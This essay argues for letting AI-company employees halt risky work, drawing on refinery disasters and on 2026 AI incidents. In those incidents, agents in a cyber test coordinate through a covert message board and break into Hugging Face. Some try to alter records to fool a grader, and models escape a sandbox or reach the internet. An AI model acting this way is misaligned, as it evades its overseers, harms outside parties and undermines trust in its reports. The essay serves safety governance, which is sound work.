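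Both employees had the authority to insist, but they only offered advice, which a manager could reject. They may not have thought an ordinary worker could order a shutdown, whatever the policy allowed. A recent incident would have encouraged that view. In April 2010, operators objected to running another unit with a leaking pipe, but the refinery ran it for two more days, until the leak became much worse.

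Workers at Richmond did use the authority for simpler problems. They had stopped jobs because someone had skipped a step, lacked protective equipment or was working in bad weather. These cases are closer to the crane example, since the hazard is plain and stopping costs little. Shutting down the unit would have been expensive, and the experts on the scene disagreed about whether it was necessary.

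### Toledo: they recognised the danger too late

Ten years later, two workers died at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, where employees had, if anything, more authority to stop work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) quotes a procedure that gave all employees and contractors "the right and the responsibility" to stop unsafe work. Some operating procedures also gave qualified operators full authority to shut down their unit. Some staff told investigators they felt able to use these powers and had already done so.

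On the morning of 20 September 2022, an operator outside in the plant became worried about a pipe carrying naphtha, a light and very flammable petroleum liquid. Within two minutes the operator made several urgent radio calls, including "Somebody needs to make a call out here ASAP". The operator also asked for approval to close off a relief valve. About 25 minutes later a small fitting broke off and naphtha escaped. Staff carried out an emergency shutdown of the unit, but too late to prevent the leak.

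The operator had the authority to make that decision but asked someone else to make it. A manager who heard those words might have treated them as a request for a decision. A policy could prevent this by treating any clear warning as a call to stop, whether or not the speaker uses an official phrase.

The leak and shutdown upset other parts of the refinery. By evening, naphtha was overflowing into a drum and from there into the pipes that supplied fuel gas to the furnaces. A control-room operator later told investigators that the situation had looked like a "normal upset" that the crew could handle. Operators received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, according to a separate summary by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. While trying to empty the drum, workers released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire, killing two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey.

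The night shift's coordinator shut down the refinery as soon as he or she learned that liquid had reached the furnaces, and later called it "a very easy decision". By then it was too late to prevent the consequences. Better protection from reprisals would probably not have helped that evening, because the people involved did not yet understand how bad things were. They needed better information about the state of the plant, or equipment that automatically cut off the flow when the vessel became too full.

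The failures at Richmond and Toledo therefore need different remedies. Some people at Richmond recognised the danger but deferred to the group, while the evening shift at Toledo did not recognise it in time. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might understand an alarming test result and say nothing, or might mistake it for an ordinary software fault.

### Does the authority prevent accidents?

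Investigations are a poor guide to how often stop-work authority succeeds, because no one investigates when a worker stops a job and nothing happens. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. Investigations are useful mainly for showing how the authority can fail when the people on the scene have it and the danger is real.

The three field studies don't settle the question either, because none compared accident rates with and without a stop-work policy. Havinga and colleagues write that efforts to encourage stopping have had "limited success". They also discuss *crew resource management*, a type of training developed for airline crews. Its early versions especially taught junior members to challenge their superiors. Some of these programmes made people more willing to speak up during exercises, but that willingness may not last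 when a real captain disagrees. The research that Havinga and colleagues cite has not found that the training as a whole improves safety, in aviation or elsewhere.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers the authority worth having but unreliable. In its Toledo report, the board calls it a "last resort" and tells companies not to depend on it to prevent a catastrophe. A worker usually has to use it during a stressful event, after the other safeguards have failed, and often against the view of a group.

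The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had reached a similar view after a 1999 fire killed four workers at the Tosco Avon refinery in Martinez, California. Tosco's managers argued that the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The board answered, according to its Richmond report, that planning the job well would have been a better safeguard. Once work is under way, the pressure to finish is greater, idle contractors cost money, and a worker may have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions.

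Tosco's argument also shows how a company can use the authority against its staff. Havinga and colleagues point out that many policies make stopping a duty, often with a signed pledge, which lets a company hold workers responsible after an accident. An AI developer that required every employee to stop unsafe work could later blame a junior engineer for a decision that its executives had approved. It would be fairer to permit staff to stop work while the people who run the project remain responsible for the danger.

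Even so, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board did not recommend abandoning the authority. Before its final report on Richmond, it had urged California to let refinery workers stop work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened. California's 2017 rule gave most workers less authority than that. After Toledo, according to its *Status Change Summary*, the board asked for detailed procedures and regular training on how to use the authority, especially in abnormal situations such as a flood of alarms.

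The refinery's new owner, the Ohio Refining Company, responded by writing a procedure with help from the local union. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 44* records that the procedure gives examples of when to consider stopping work, and that the company trained employees and contractors and handed out cards and posters. The examples are probably the most useful part, since the staff at Toledo already had a general right to stop work but did not recognise that it was time to use it. It is hard to predict from the procedure alone whether they will recognise when to stop next time.

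### Give people another way to do the job

The water crews stopped most readily when they knew who could finish the job and how. Havinga and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations give workers an alternative as well as permission to stop. A procedure could explain what to do when a crew can't meet one of the procedure's requirements, or the company could set up a specialist team to take over difficult jobs. They also suggest involving workers in planning and teaching new staff when to hand work over, so that changing course becomes an ordinary part of the job.

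This advice is based on one department of one utility, where another crew could usually return the next day, and it would have to change for work that is hard to interrupt. But it fits the other evidence fairly well, because many of the reasons people stay silent concern what happens after a stop. They fear that the job will stall, that colleagues will resent the extra work, or that the same task will resume an hour later under the same conditions.

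Toyota's *andon cord* applies a similar idea on an assembly line. A worker who notices a fault pulls the cord to call a team leader for help. The line stops only if they can't fix the fault before the car reaches a set point, so the worker can ask for help early without deciding alone whether the fault justifies stopping the line. Most pulls concern quality or delays, so even a high number would be weak evidence that people readily stop dangerous work.

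An alternative can also tempt people to keep going when they should stop. At Richmond, the hope of fitting a clamp gave the group a reason to leave the unit running, although the pipe was probably too thin to hold one. After the fire, Chevron adopted a leak protocol specifying when staff must shut a unit down, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that this protocol would have required a shutdown at Richmond. Under such a rule, a worker only has to point out that the leak meets the criteria, which is much easier than persuading 40 colleagues that they have misjudged the danger.

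An AI developer could use both approaches. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model under test can reach the internet. She would find it easier to stop the test if a second, better isolated set of machines were ready to run it, and if her manager had already agreed to move the deadline after a stop. If the model had actually connected to an outside system, the company could require the test to end at once, so she would not have to argue about whether the connection was harmless.

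## What an AI employee could stop, and what a call would set in motion

A developer can halt one piece of AI work while the rest carries on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but also announced that Anthropic had put off its next frontier training run. An employee's call would likewise apply to a particular run, test or use of a model, and some of these are much cheaper and safer to stop than others.

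### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. The pause came after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed-off set of machines that should have contained it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources to safety.

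Anthropic described a narrower stoppage in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. An *environment* is a set of tasks, with the simulated computers or websites they need, that a model practises on during reinforcement learning. A company can remove the risky environments and keep training with the others.

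OpenAI's second pause was much wider. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during training, and OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September the company had also decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India quoted it in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). (Inference means running a model to get answers or actions from it, and tool use means letting it operate other software, such as a browser.)

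The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 1 October as the restart date for reinforcement learning and internal inference. An eleven-day pause would have started on the day of the incident, but Condon (2026) dated the decision to 25 September in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI may have stopped the one run first and the rest later.

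Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, applied to work that had not begun. The company moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, so that it had time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident had prompted the decision.

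Outsiders have little way to check this. A sceptical newsletter, techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. But it also quotes the company's October share prospectus, which mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

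Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. The accounts of the other pauses name only the company, and none credits a junior employee with starting one. This is only weak evidence that no junior employee did, since an engineer could have raised the first alarm without appearing in a news report. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that, during the run OpenAI stopped on 20 September, a monitoring system flagged the model's behaviour and a person then began to review it. The article does not identify the reviewer or whoever ordered the stop.

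In July, more than 1,100 employees at four companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the letter is poor evidence of what one engineer could achieve alone.

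### What each kind of stop would cost

Interrupting pre-training is expensive but fairly safe. The software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume. After a stop, engineers load the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. If the model isn't connected to anything outside the run, an abrupt stop has no obvious danger comparable to the pressure that builds up in a refinery unit after a sudden shutdown. Hastings-Woodhouse describes pausing a single run as technically uncomplicated, but expects the need for permissions to make it take longer.

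Much of the direct cost comes from idle chips. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips, each costing the company $2 an hour. These are round numbers for illustration, and a drafter should replace them with the company's own:

100,000 chips × $2 an hour × 24 hours = $4.8 million a day

On those figures a one-hour hold would cost $200,000, or less if another team could use the chips in the meantime.

Delay also gives competitors time to catch up. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial loss, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's six-week delay lasted about as long as a thousand one-hour holds. Hour for hour, a hold in the middle of a run is more disruptive than a delay before it starts, because Anthropic could plan other work for its chips during the delay. Even so, the objection that a safety pause hands the lead to a rival is much weaker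 against a one-hour hold than against a pause of weeks.

Reinforcement learning can resume from a checkpoint too, but it is harder to stop cleanly because the model has been operating other machines. A program the model started may keep running after training stops, so whoever carries out the stop has to reach those machines too and confirm that nothing is still running. However, the stop may cost less, because the company can often remove one environment without idling the whole cluster.

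Stopping an evaluation usually wastes little computing time, but the company loses the information the test would have produced. If the company halts a cyber evaluation and keeps preparing the model for launch, it may release a model it understands less well. A call that stops a safety test should therefore also delay any decision that depends on the result.

Internal deployment can stop in stages. The company could take away the model's tools but let staff keep asking it questions, or it could switch the model off entirely. Switching it off would deprive staff of a good deal of help, some of it with safety. According to Mathur, Anthropic uses Claude to help it replace outside software more quickly with more secure versions of its own, so losing Claude would slow that work.

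A company can also withhold a model from one kind of work. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt, and techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts. Still, with such a rule, an employee could call for a halt only to using the model to develop its successor, and her colleagues could keep using it to find security holes.

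Stopping a public release is least disruptive before the launch. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers kept access to the company's existing products during the November delay. The company may still lose a lot. techtrenches.dev quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

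Stopping a model after its launch can harm the people who use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes one such case. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who used Mythos lost a tool for protecting their systems. Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after it had trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government.

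Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or software companies had spent a year building into their work would do much more damage. The order also affected far more people than the government intended, because Anthropic had no way to cut off only the people the government was targeting.

These differences suggest that one rule for every kind of work would be a mistake. A company could let any employee immediately pause a training run, a test or a model's use of tools inside the company. For a product already on the market, an employee's call could trigger an urgent review, with a trained person on duty who could switch off the dangerous feature. California's refinery rule divides authority in much the same way.

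### Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure

The fullest published account of how a junior employee's call might work at an AI project is the one Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025. It covers training runs and has five steps:

1. A member of the technical staff suspects that further development of a model could create an extreme and imminent risk. The model might be trying to break out of its training environment, for instance, or becoming persuasive enough to manipulate the people overseeing it. However junior they are, they may order the run to halt at once.
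2. A single point of contact carries out the order. Nobody else has to agree.
3. The person who called the halt explains it to more senior staff. This could mean sending a justification to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within the hour.
4. If the threat seems credible, the matter could go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it.
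5. If nobody lower down has resolved the concern, the board decides whether to resume the run or extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical teams must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that going ahead would not pose an intolerable risk.

The second step addresses a concern from the refinery rules, that someone who doesn't understand a process may do damage by stopping it. The point of contact, rather than the employee who calls a halt, needs to know how to save a checkpoint and which machines to disconnect.

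Hastings-Woodhouse would rotate the job among senior staff and bar whoever holds it from interacting with the model, in case the model has learned to manipulate people. A company would also need a deputy on every shift, because if only one person can carry out a stop, nobody can do it while that person is asleep or on a plane.

Parts of the procedure would not transfer from a government-run project to a company. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the president could also order a halt, and Congress would give the board its legal authority. A private company would have to write the powers into its own policy, and its directors may not be available within a few hours. It could name a senior executive from outside the project to take the board's place in most cases, and involve the board only in long pauses of the most important runs.

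A drafter also has to decide what happens if the hour passes and no senior person has answered. If longer pauses need approval, the run could presumably restart by default. Offshore, the work stays stopped until the person with ultimate work authority decides it is safe. That default is better for a model that may be acting on outside systems, because otherwise a manager could end the hold by ignoring it. For a pre-training run with no outside connections, a company might reasonably let the hold lapse after a fixed time.

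Requiring a full safety case after every call may be too demanding. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet build one for models significantly more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. That may be right for a decision about whether to train such a model at all. But few engineers would ask about a strange log entry if the question could shut down a run until someone solved an open research problem. After an ordinary hold, the team should only have to show that the particular danger was absent or that they have fixed it.

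Hastings-Woodhouse also offers a weaker version for a project that fears sabotage by its own staff. Employees could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk monitoring team would have to review the request quickly while the run continued. Whether this is safe depends on how quickly a model could do serious harm, which experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse considers it most cautious to let any employee pause a run immediately, but to require senior approval for pauses longer than an hour to limit the damage a saboteur could do.

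OpenAI's incident on 20 September is a useful test of the weaker version, in which an employee can only request a pause. The monitoring system flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. A request to pause would also have left the model running during the review.

### Perez's four questions

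Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that much of the difficulty in stopping an AI system lies in deciding who may use the "kill switch" and when, although the phrase makes it sound like an engineering problem. He breaks the problem into four questions that a drafter can ask about each kind of work.

Perez analysed 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, and the harm was informational, economic or societal, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to act. In such cases involving physical harm or *agentic* systems, which carry out tasks by themselves using other software, they mostly lacked the technical means.

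The percentages are rough, because two language models sorted the incidents and a collection of harms will leave out many systems that someone stopped in time. But they are still a reason not to treat stop-work authority purely as a matter of permission. An employee may be authorized to stop a group of AI agents and find that nobody has a reliable way to do it. Perez adds that stopping an agent in one place may leave it running in another, and that a capable system may work around the attempt. A company should therefore list the ways to stop each kind of work and rehearse them before it tells staff they may call for a stop.

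Executives now decide whether to stop work, and the proposal would let any employee impose the first short hold. Perez's simplest case is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone present may press. But in February 2026 a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. An AI company's version, perhaps a telephone number or a command in the staff chat system, would be far less visible unless the company showed it to everyone.

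Longer stops should require stronger evidence. An employee should be able to stop work for an hour if they honestly believe there is a danger and can point to something specific, such as a log entry or a test score. Extending the stop to a day should require a reviewer to find the concern credible. The company can decide in advance that some events, such as an unauthorised connection to an outside system, are enough to justify a stop.

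At Richmond, the inspectors' measurements of the pipe carried more weight than the doubts of people who could see it dripping. An AI company could make the same mistake if the reviewers heard only from the team that built the test. The review should include the employee who made the call and someone who understands the system but has no stake in its deadline. It should also include the team's engineers, who may know of a harmless explanation.

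Anyone drafting a stop-work policy will find little to copy in the documents Perez studied. He examined forty laws and other governance documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

### One call, from alarm to restart

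Suppose a company is testing how well a new model handles long computer tasks, on machines that should have no outside connection. The times below are invented, but the first two intervals follow those OpenAI reported for 20 September.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | The model connects to an outside system. Nobody knows yet. |
| 14:15 | Monitoring software sends an alert. |
| 14:18 | A junior engineer reads the alert and cannot tell whether the connection is real. She phones the point of contact and says that the test may be reaching outside systems. |
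| 14:22 | The point of contact cuts the machines off from the network, pauses the test and saves its state. The hold begins. |
| 14:35 | A second person checks that the traffic has ended and that nothing from the test is running elsewhere. They copy the logs to a place the model cannot reach. |
| 15:18 | The engineer's short written explanation is due. It says what she saw and what she still doesn't know. |
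| 16:30 | Two reviewers from outside the project meet the engineer and the test team. They conclude that the connection was real and extend the hold. The company warns the owner of the outside system. |
| 19:00 | A senior executive from outside the project approves a hold of up to three days. |
| Wednesday | The team finds the fault and closes it. They discover that two other tests share it, and the point of contact stops those too. |
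| Thursday 11:00 | People who did not build the repair try to get past it and fail. |
| Thursday 15:00 | The executive approves the restart and records the reasons. The test begins again with closer monitoring. |

In this example the test stops 22 minutes after the first connection. At OpenAI the delay could have been as long as two hours and 48 minutes, if the alert took the full 15 minutes. Permission to stop may not have been the only thing missing there. Exame reports that an automatic stop did not happen when the company expected it to, which confused the people responding. They may have thought for a while that the run had already ended. The check at 14:35 is meant to catch that mistake, and it should use network records or the machines themselves, because a status page could be wrong.

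The engineer makes her call before she knows whether she is right. If the reviewers had found by 14:50 that the "outside" address belonged to the company's own stored copy of a website, they could have released the hold at once, and the test would have lost about half an hour. The reviewers should still thank her and correct the misleading alert, or the next engineer will learn to ignore it.

The test in the example restarts from the beginning, since the outside connection may have spoiled the earlier results. For a training run, the team would have to decide which checkpoint to resume from. The latest one saves the most work, but if the model has been earning high scores by getting around its restrictions, that checkpoint has already learned to do so. Going back three days would throw away $14.4 million of computing at the illustrative rate above. The team could instead keep the latest checkpoint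 and train the bad behaviour out of it, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns against hasty patches of this kind because research has found that they can lead to deception and other problems.

Deciding that a repair is good enough is harder than deciding to stop. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to break out and reach the live internet. The company fixed these problems and tightened its network restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that it also barred internet access. This is much stronger evidence than a promise to be careful, because the company tried to defeat its own safeguards and published some of what went wrong.

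But OpenAI had said it would resume when it was confident in its safeguards, which left it to judge its own repairs. It also said that future models may find other gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, had separately found several weaknesses in its internal systems earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but in October they said they had not verified the fixes. After a serious call, a company could ask an outside assessor to check the repair before work restarts. That would take longer, so it makes sense to arrange the assessor's access in advance.

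## Who at an AI developer can see that something is dangerous

The junior engineer in that example could stop the test because an alert reached her. Most of her colleagues would have heard about the connection later, if at all. The value of stop-work authority at a frontier developer depends heavily on how many employees would learn of a danger in time to act, and outsiders can only partly find out how many would.

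### How widely developers share evaluation results

Most staff at a frontier AI developer probably don't see detailed evaluation results before a release, but much of the case for this is inference, and it may be partly wrong at Anthropic.

Anthropic promises to share its Risk Reports, some lightly redacted, with staff who hold regular clearance, so a sizeable group should learn the main findings about its models' dangers. But the reports come out months apart, so an employee might not read about a worrying result until colleagues have worked with the model for weeks. We also can't tell from this promise how many people see a result on the day it comes in.

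The evidence on OpenAI is less direct. Its Safety Advisory Group must see results to recommend safeguards, but it is less clear who else sees them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report on the incident that only a small number of staff used the research model behind most of it. This suggests that few people saw that model's test results, but OpenAI gives no figure.

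Staff can also learn a lot informally. In April 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read discussions in which employees shared details of its latest technology, according to Newser's *OpenAI Kept Mum After Hacker Stole Its Secrets*. Employees who didn't strictly need technical details seem to have learned them anyway at that time, though the company may work differently now.

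Former employees' accounts reveal more about what OpenAI did with warnings than about who received them. David Robinson, who led the company's work on safety transparency, argued after leaving that it tends to fix safety problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He could be right whether few or many employees see the test results.

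Google DeepMind's practice is unclear, and a drafter would have to ask the company about it. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all twelve published policies, including DeepMind's, provide for some internal or external oversight. But an oversight committee can receive results without anyone else seeing them.

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a document describing how they tested the model and what they found. Any employee can then read the published results, but by then the company has already decided to release the model. A model that stays inside the company may never get a card. OpenAI never intended to release the research model in the Hugging Face incident, so staff could not have counted on a card to warn them about it.

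### Why a test result is harder to read than a gas leak

The painter who smelled gas needed no special training to know that something was wrong. But a dangerous capability may become apparent only in testing, and someone then has to interpret the result. Perez similarly contrasts AI agents with an escalator accident, which anyone can recognise.

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers might give the model to one group of novices and withhold it from another. They would then have to judge whether the difference between the groups' results matters, and whether the exercise resembles a real attempt to make a weapon. An employee who hears only that the model scored 71% on a biology exam has little idea whether the model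 is dangerous.

Even a simple score can mislead. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test in the Hugging Face incident, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. A model that solved all the others would score 78%, which someone unfamiliar with the test could easily mistake for a middling result. A low score can also understate a model's abilities if the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. Only seven of the twelve published policies included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

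Danger can be hard to recognize even with full access to the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the Hugging Face incident for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They worked on its premises for six days and spent roughly $400,000 of computing on AI agents to search the material. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. An employee who looked through the same files between meetings would probably have understood very little.

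### What staff can notice without the results

People who never see a test score can still notice that something has gone wrong with the work around it:

- **Odd agent behaviour.** A coding agent changes files that have nothing to do with its task, or someone finds a note in a shared folder that one agent has left for another.
- **Skipped steps.** The release checklist has no date beside a test that the safety framework requires.
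- **Shortened testing.** The red-teamers expected three weeks with the model and got four days.
- **Missing safeguards.** A run starts before anyone has switched on the monitoring, or a new model appears in the staff chat tool without its usual filters.

Employees don't need expertise in biology or hacking to notice these things. An engineer who maintains servers or a project manager who keeps the schedule may well notice them before the safety team does.

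Each sign can also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI switched off some safeguards in its cyber tests to measure what the models could do without them. An employee who noticed the missing filters might have drawn the wrong conclusion, but she could reasonably have asked what was protecting everyone else while the filters were off.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed.

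The Times saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and it is unclear which tests they had in mind. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. But OpenAI's own report partly supports the employees. In it, the company acknowledges that it had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than on research runs and tests.

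### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board inside a software store that OpenAI ran for them. About 1,200 agents used the board during the main period of the incident, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

People at OpenAI had noticed parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. The table follows OpenAI's account, except that the Hugging Face entry also draws on Perez.

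| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Security leaders apparently did not hear about the board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which they traced to a cyber test and the message board | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
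| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Signs that someone had gained administrator control of the software store | They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its own systems | It stopped the intrusion and announced it, without knowing the source |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's responders | Unusual account activity, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

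This chronology depends largely on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company not to examine its safeguards or its own investigation, and they concentrated on the agents' conduct from 7 to 13 July. They can therefore tell us very little about which employees noticed it.

The clearest chance to stop came on 27 June, two weeks before the main attack. The on-call staff knew about the message board and considered ending the test, so they could presumably have had it stopped. But they seem to have had no reason to think the behaviour was serious. A cyber test is meant to produce something that looks like hacking, so they may have thought the scanning was part of the exercise. They may also not have known that another team had seen the board a month earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as warnings that the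 company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI interrupted the work a week later. Responders shut down the software store on 5 July, and cyber tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its importance. WIRED reported that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later confirmed that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". WIRED could not establish why the staff who knew had apparently not told him.

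Restarting the tests may have been the most damaging decision. By 8 July agents had found a new way to leave each other messages, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart. A person with ultimate work authority on an offshore facility can walk over and look at a hazard, but whoever let these tests resume needed to know what two other groups of colleagues had seen.

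Stopping the test on 27 June probably would not have been enough alone to prevent the attack. The attack came out of new runs that began on 7 and 8 July, and OpenAI says the research agents had been trained while the earlier message board was available to them. The stop would have had to lead someone to ask how agents had learned to communicate in this way. An answer in late May would have been even more useful, because the company might then have changed the training.

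These responders seem to have needed information more than permission. The case of the two employees who emailed executives is a better argument for stop-work authority. They noticed that a safeguard was missing and told the people in charge, who carried on. With the authority, they could have halted a test until someone turned on the monitoring or explained why it was unnecessary.

The evidence they lacked was in the logs, where the agents wrote out their reasoning in words, often very frankly. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the board. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have flagged the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate about its own system after it knew what to look for, but it is plausible given how openly the agents described their plans.

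OpenAI has since changed the default that applied on 27 June. When the safety, security and research teams are called in for a severe alert, they now have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is close to the short hold that stop-work authority would allow, except that the people on call decide whether to impose it. The company also promised to handle automated alerts and odd behaviour spotted by employees under one procedure.

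The first known test of the new rule was the incident of 20 September, when the run continued long after the 30 minutes had passed. Because there was confusion over the failed automatic stop, the incident is only partial evidence of whether staff will follow the rule.

The agents' reasoning may also become harder to read. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), a senator asked how two technical changes to the Astra model would affect oversight of its reasoning, and noted that OpenAI had acknowledged it would be harder to monitor. If a model does more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read, the company will have less readable reasoning to show a worried employee.

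### Why companies restrict access

The most familiar reason to restrict what employees can see is the risk of theft. In 2023, a hacker read OpenAI staff discussions but did not reach the systems where the company built its models, so the damage depended on what employees had written to one another. A detailed evaluation report would be more valuable to a thief, because it could give a competitor clues about how the company trained a model or show an intruder which safeguards had failed. The published investigation by Wijk and colleagues omits some details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which the company removed to protect its intellectual property.

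Some test results are dangerous in themselves. A biology test may show which instructions helped a novice past a difficult step, and a cyber test may reveal flaws in software that millions of people still use. Most staff could judge whether a release seemed reckless without reading these details.

A newer reason for secrecy is that models might read internal documents. During the July incident, agents read 956 secrets on OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios. They had also read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and some tried to alter the record of their actions because they thought a grader would check it. An evaluation report on a server that agents can reach could therefore help the next model cheat on the same test.

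Companies also worry about leaks. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. It was unclear what they were alleged to have disclosed.

A more recent dispute shows the harm that unclear rules about information can do. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, who was the technical contact for METR, says OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. The company alleges a pattern of breaches of its rules on information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging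 Face incident.

OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge who is right. But the three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were "now unclear on where they stand", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. An employee who is unsure of this may decide not to open a worrying file, or not to forward it to someone who would understand it. A stop-work policy should therefore state plainly that employees are always authorised to show evidence to the point of contact or the reviewers.

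### Forty informed people in a company of 4,000

Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees, and 40 of them see the decisive test result before a release. Suppose also that the result shows a real danger, and that each of the 40 independently has a 5% chance of calling a stop.

Each person then has a 95% chance of staying silent. The chance that all 40 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one call is the remainder:

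1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

| People who see the result | Chance of at least one call |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 59 | 95% |

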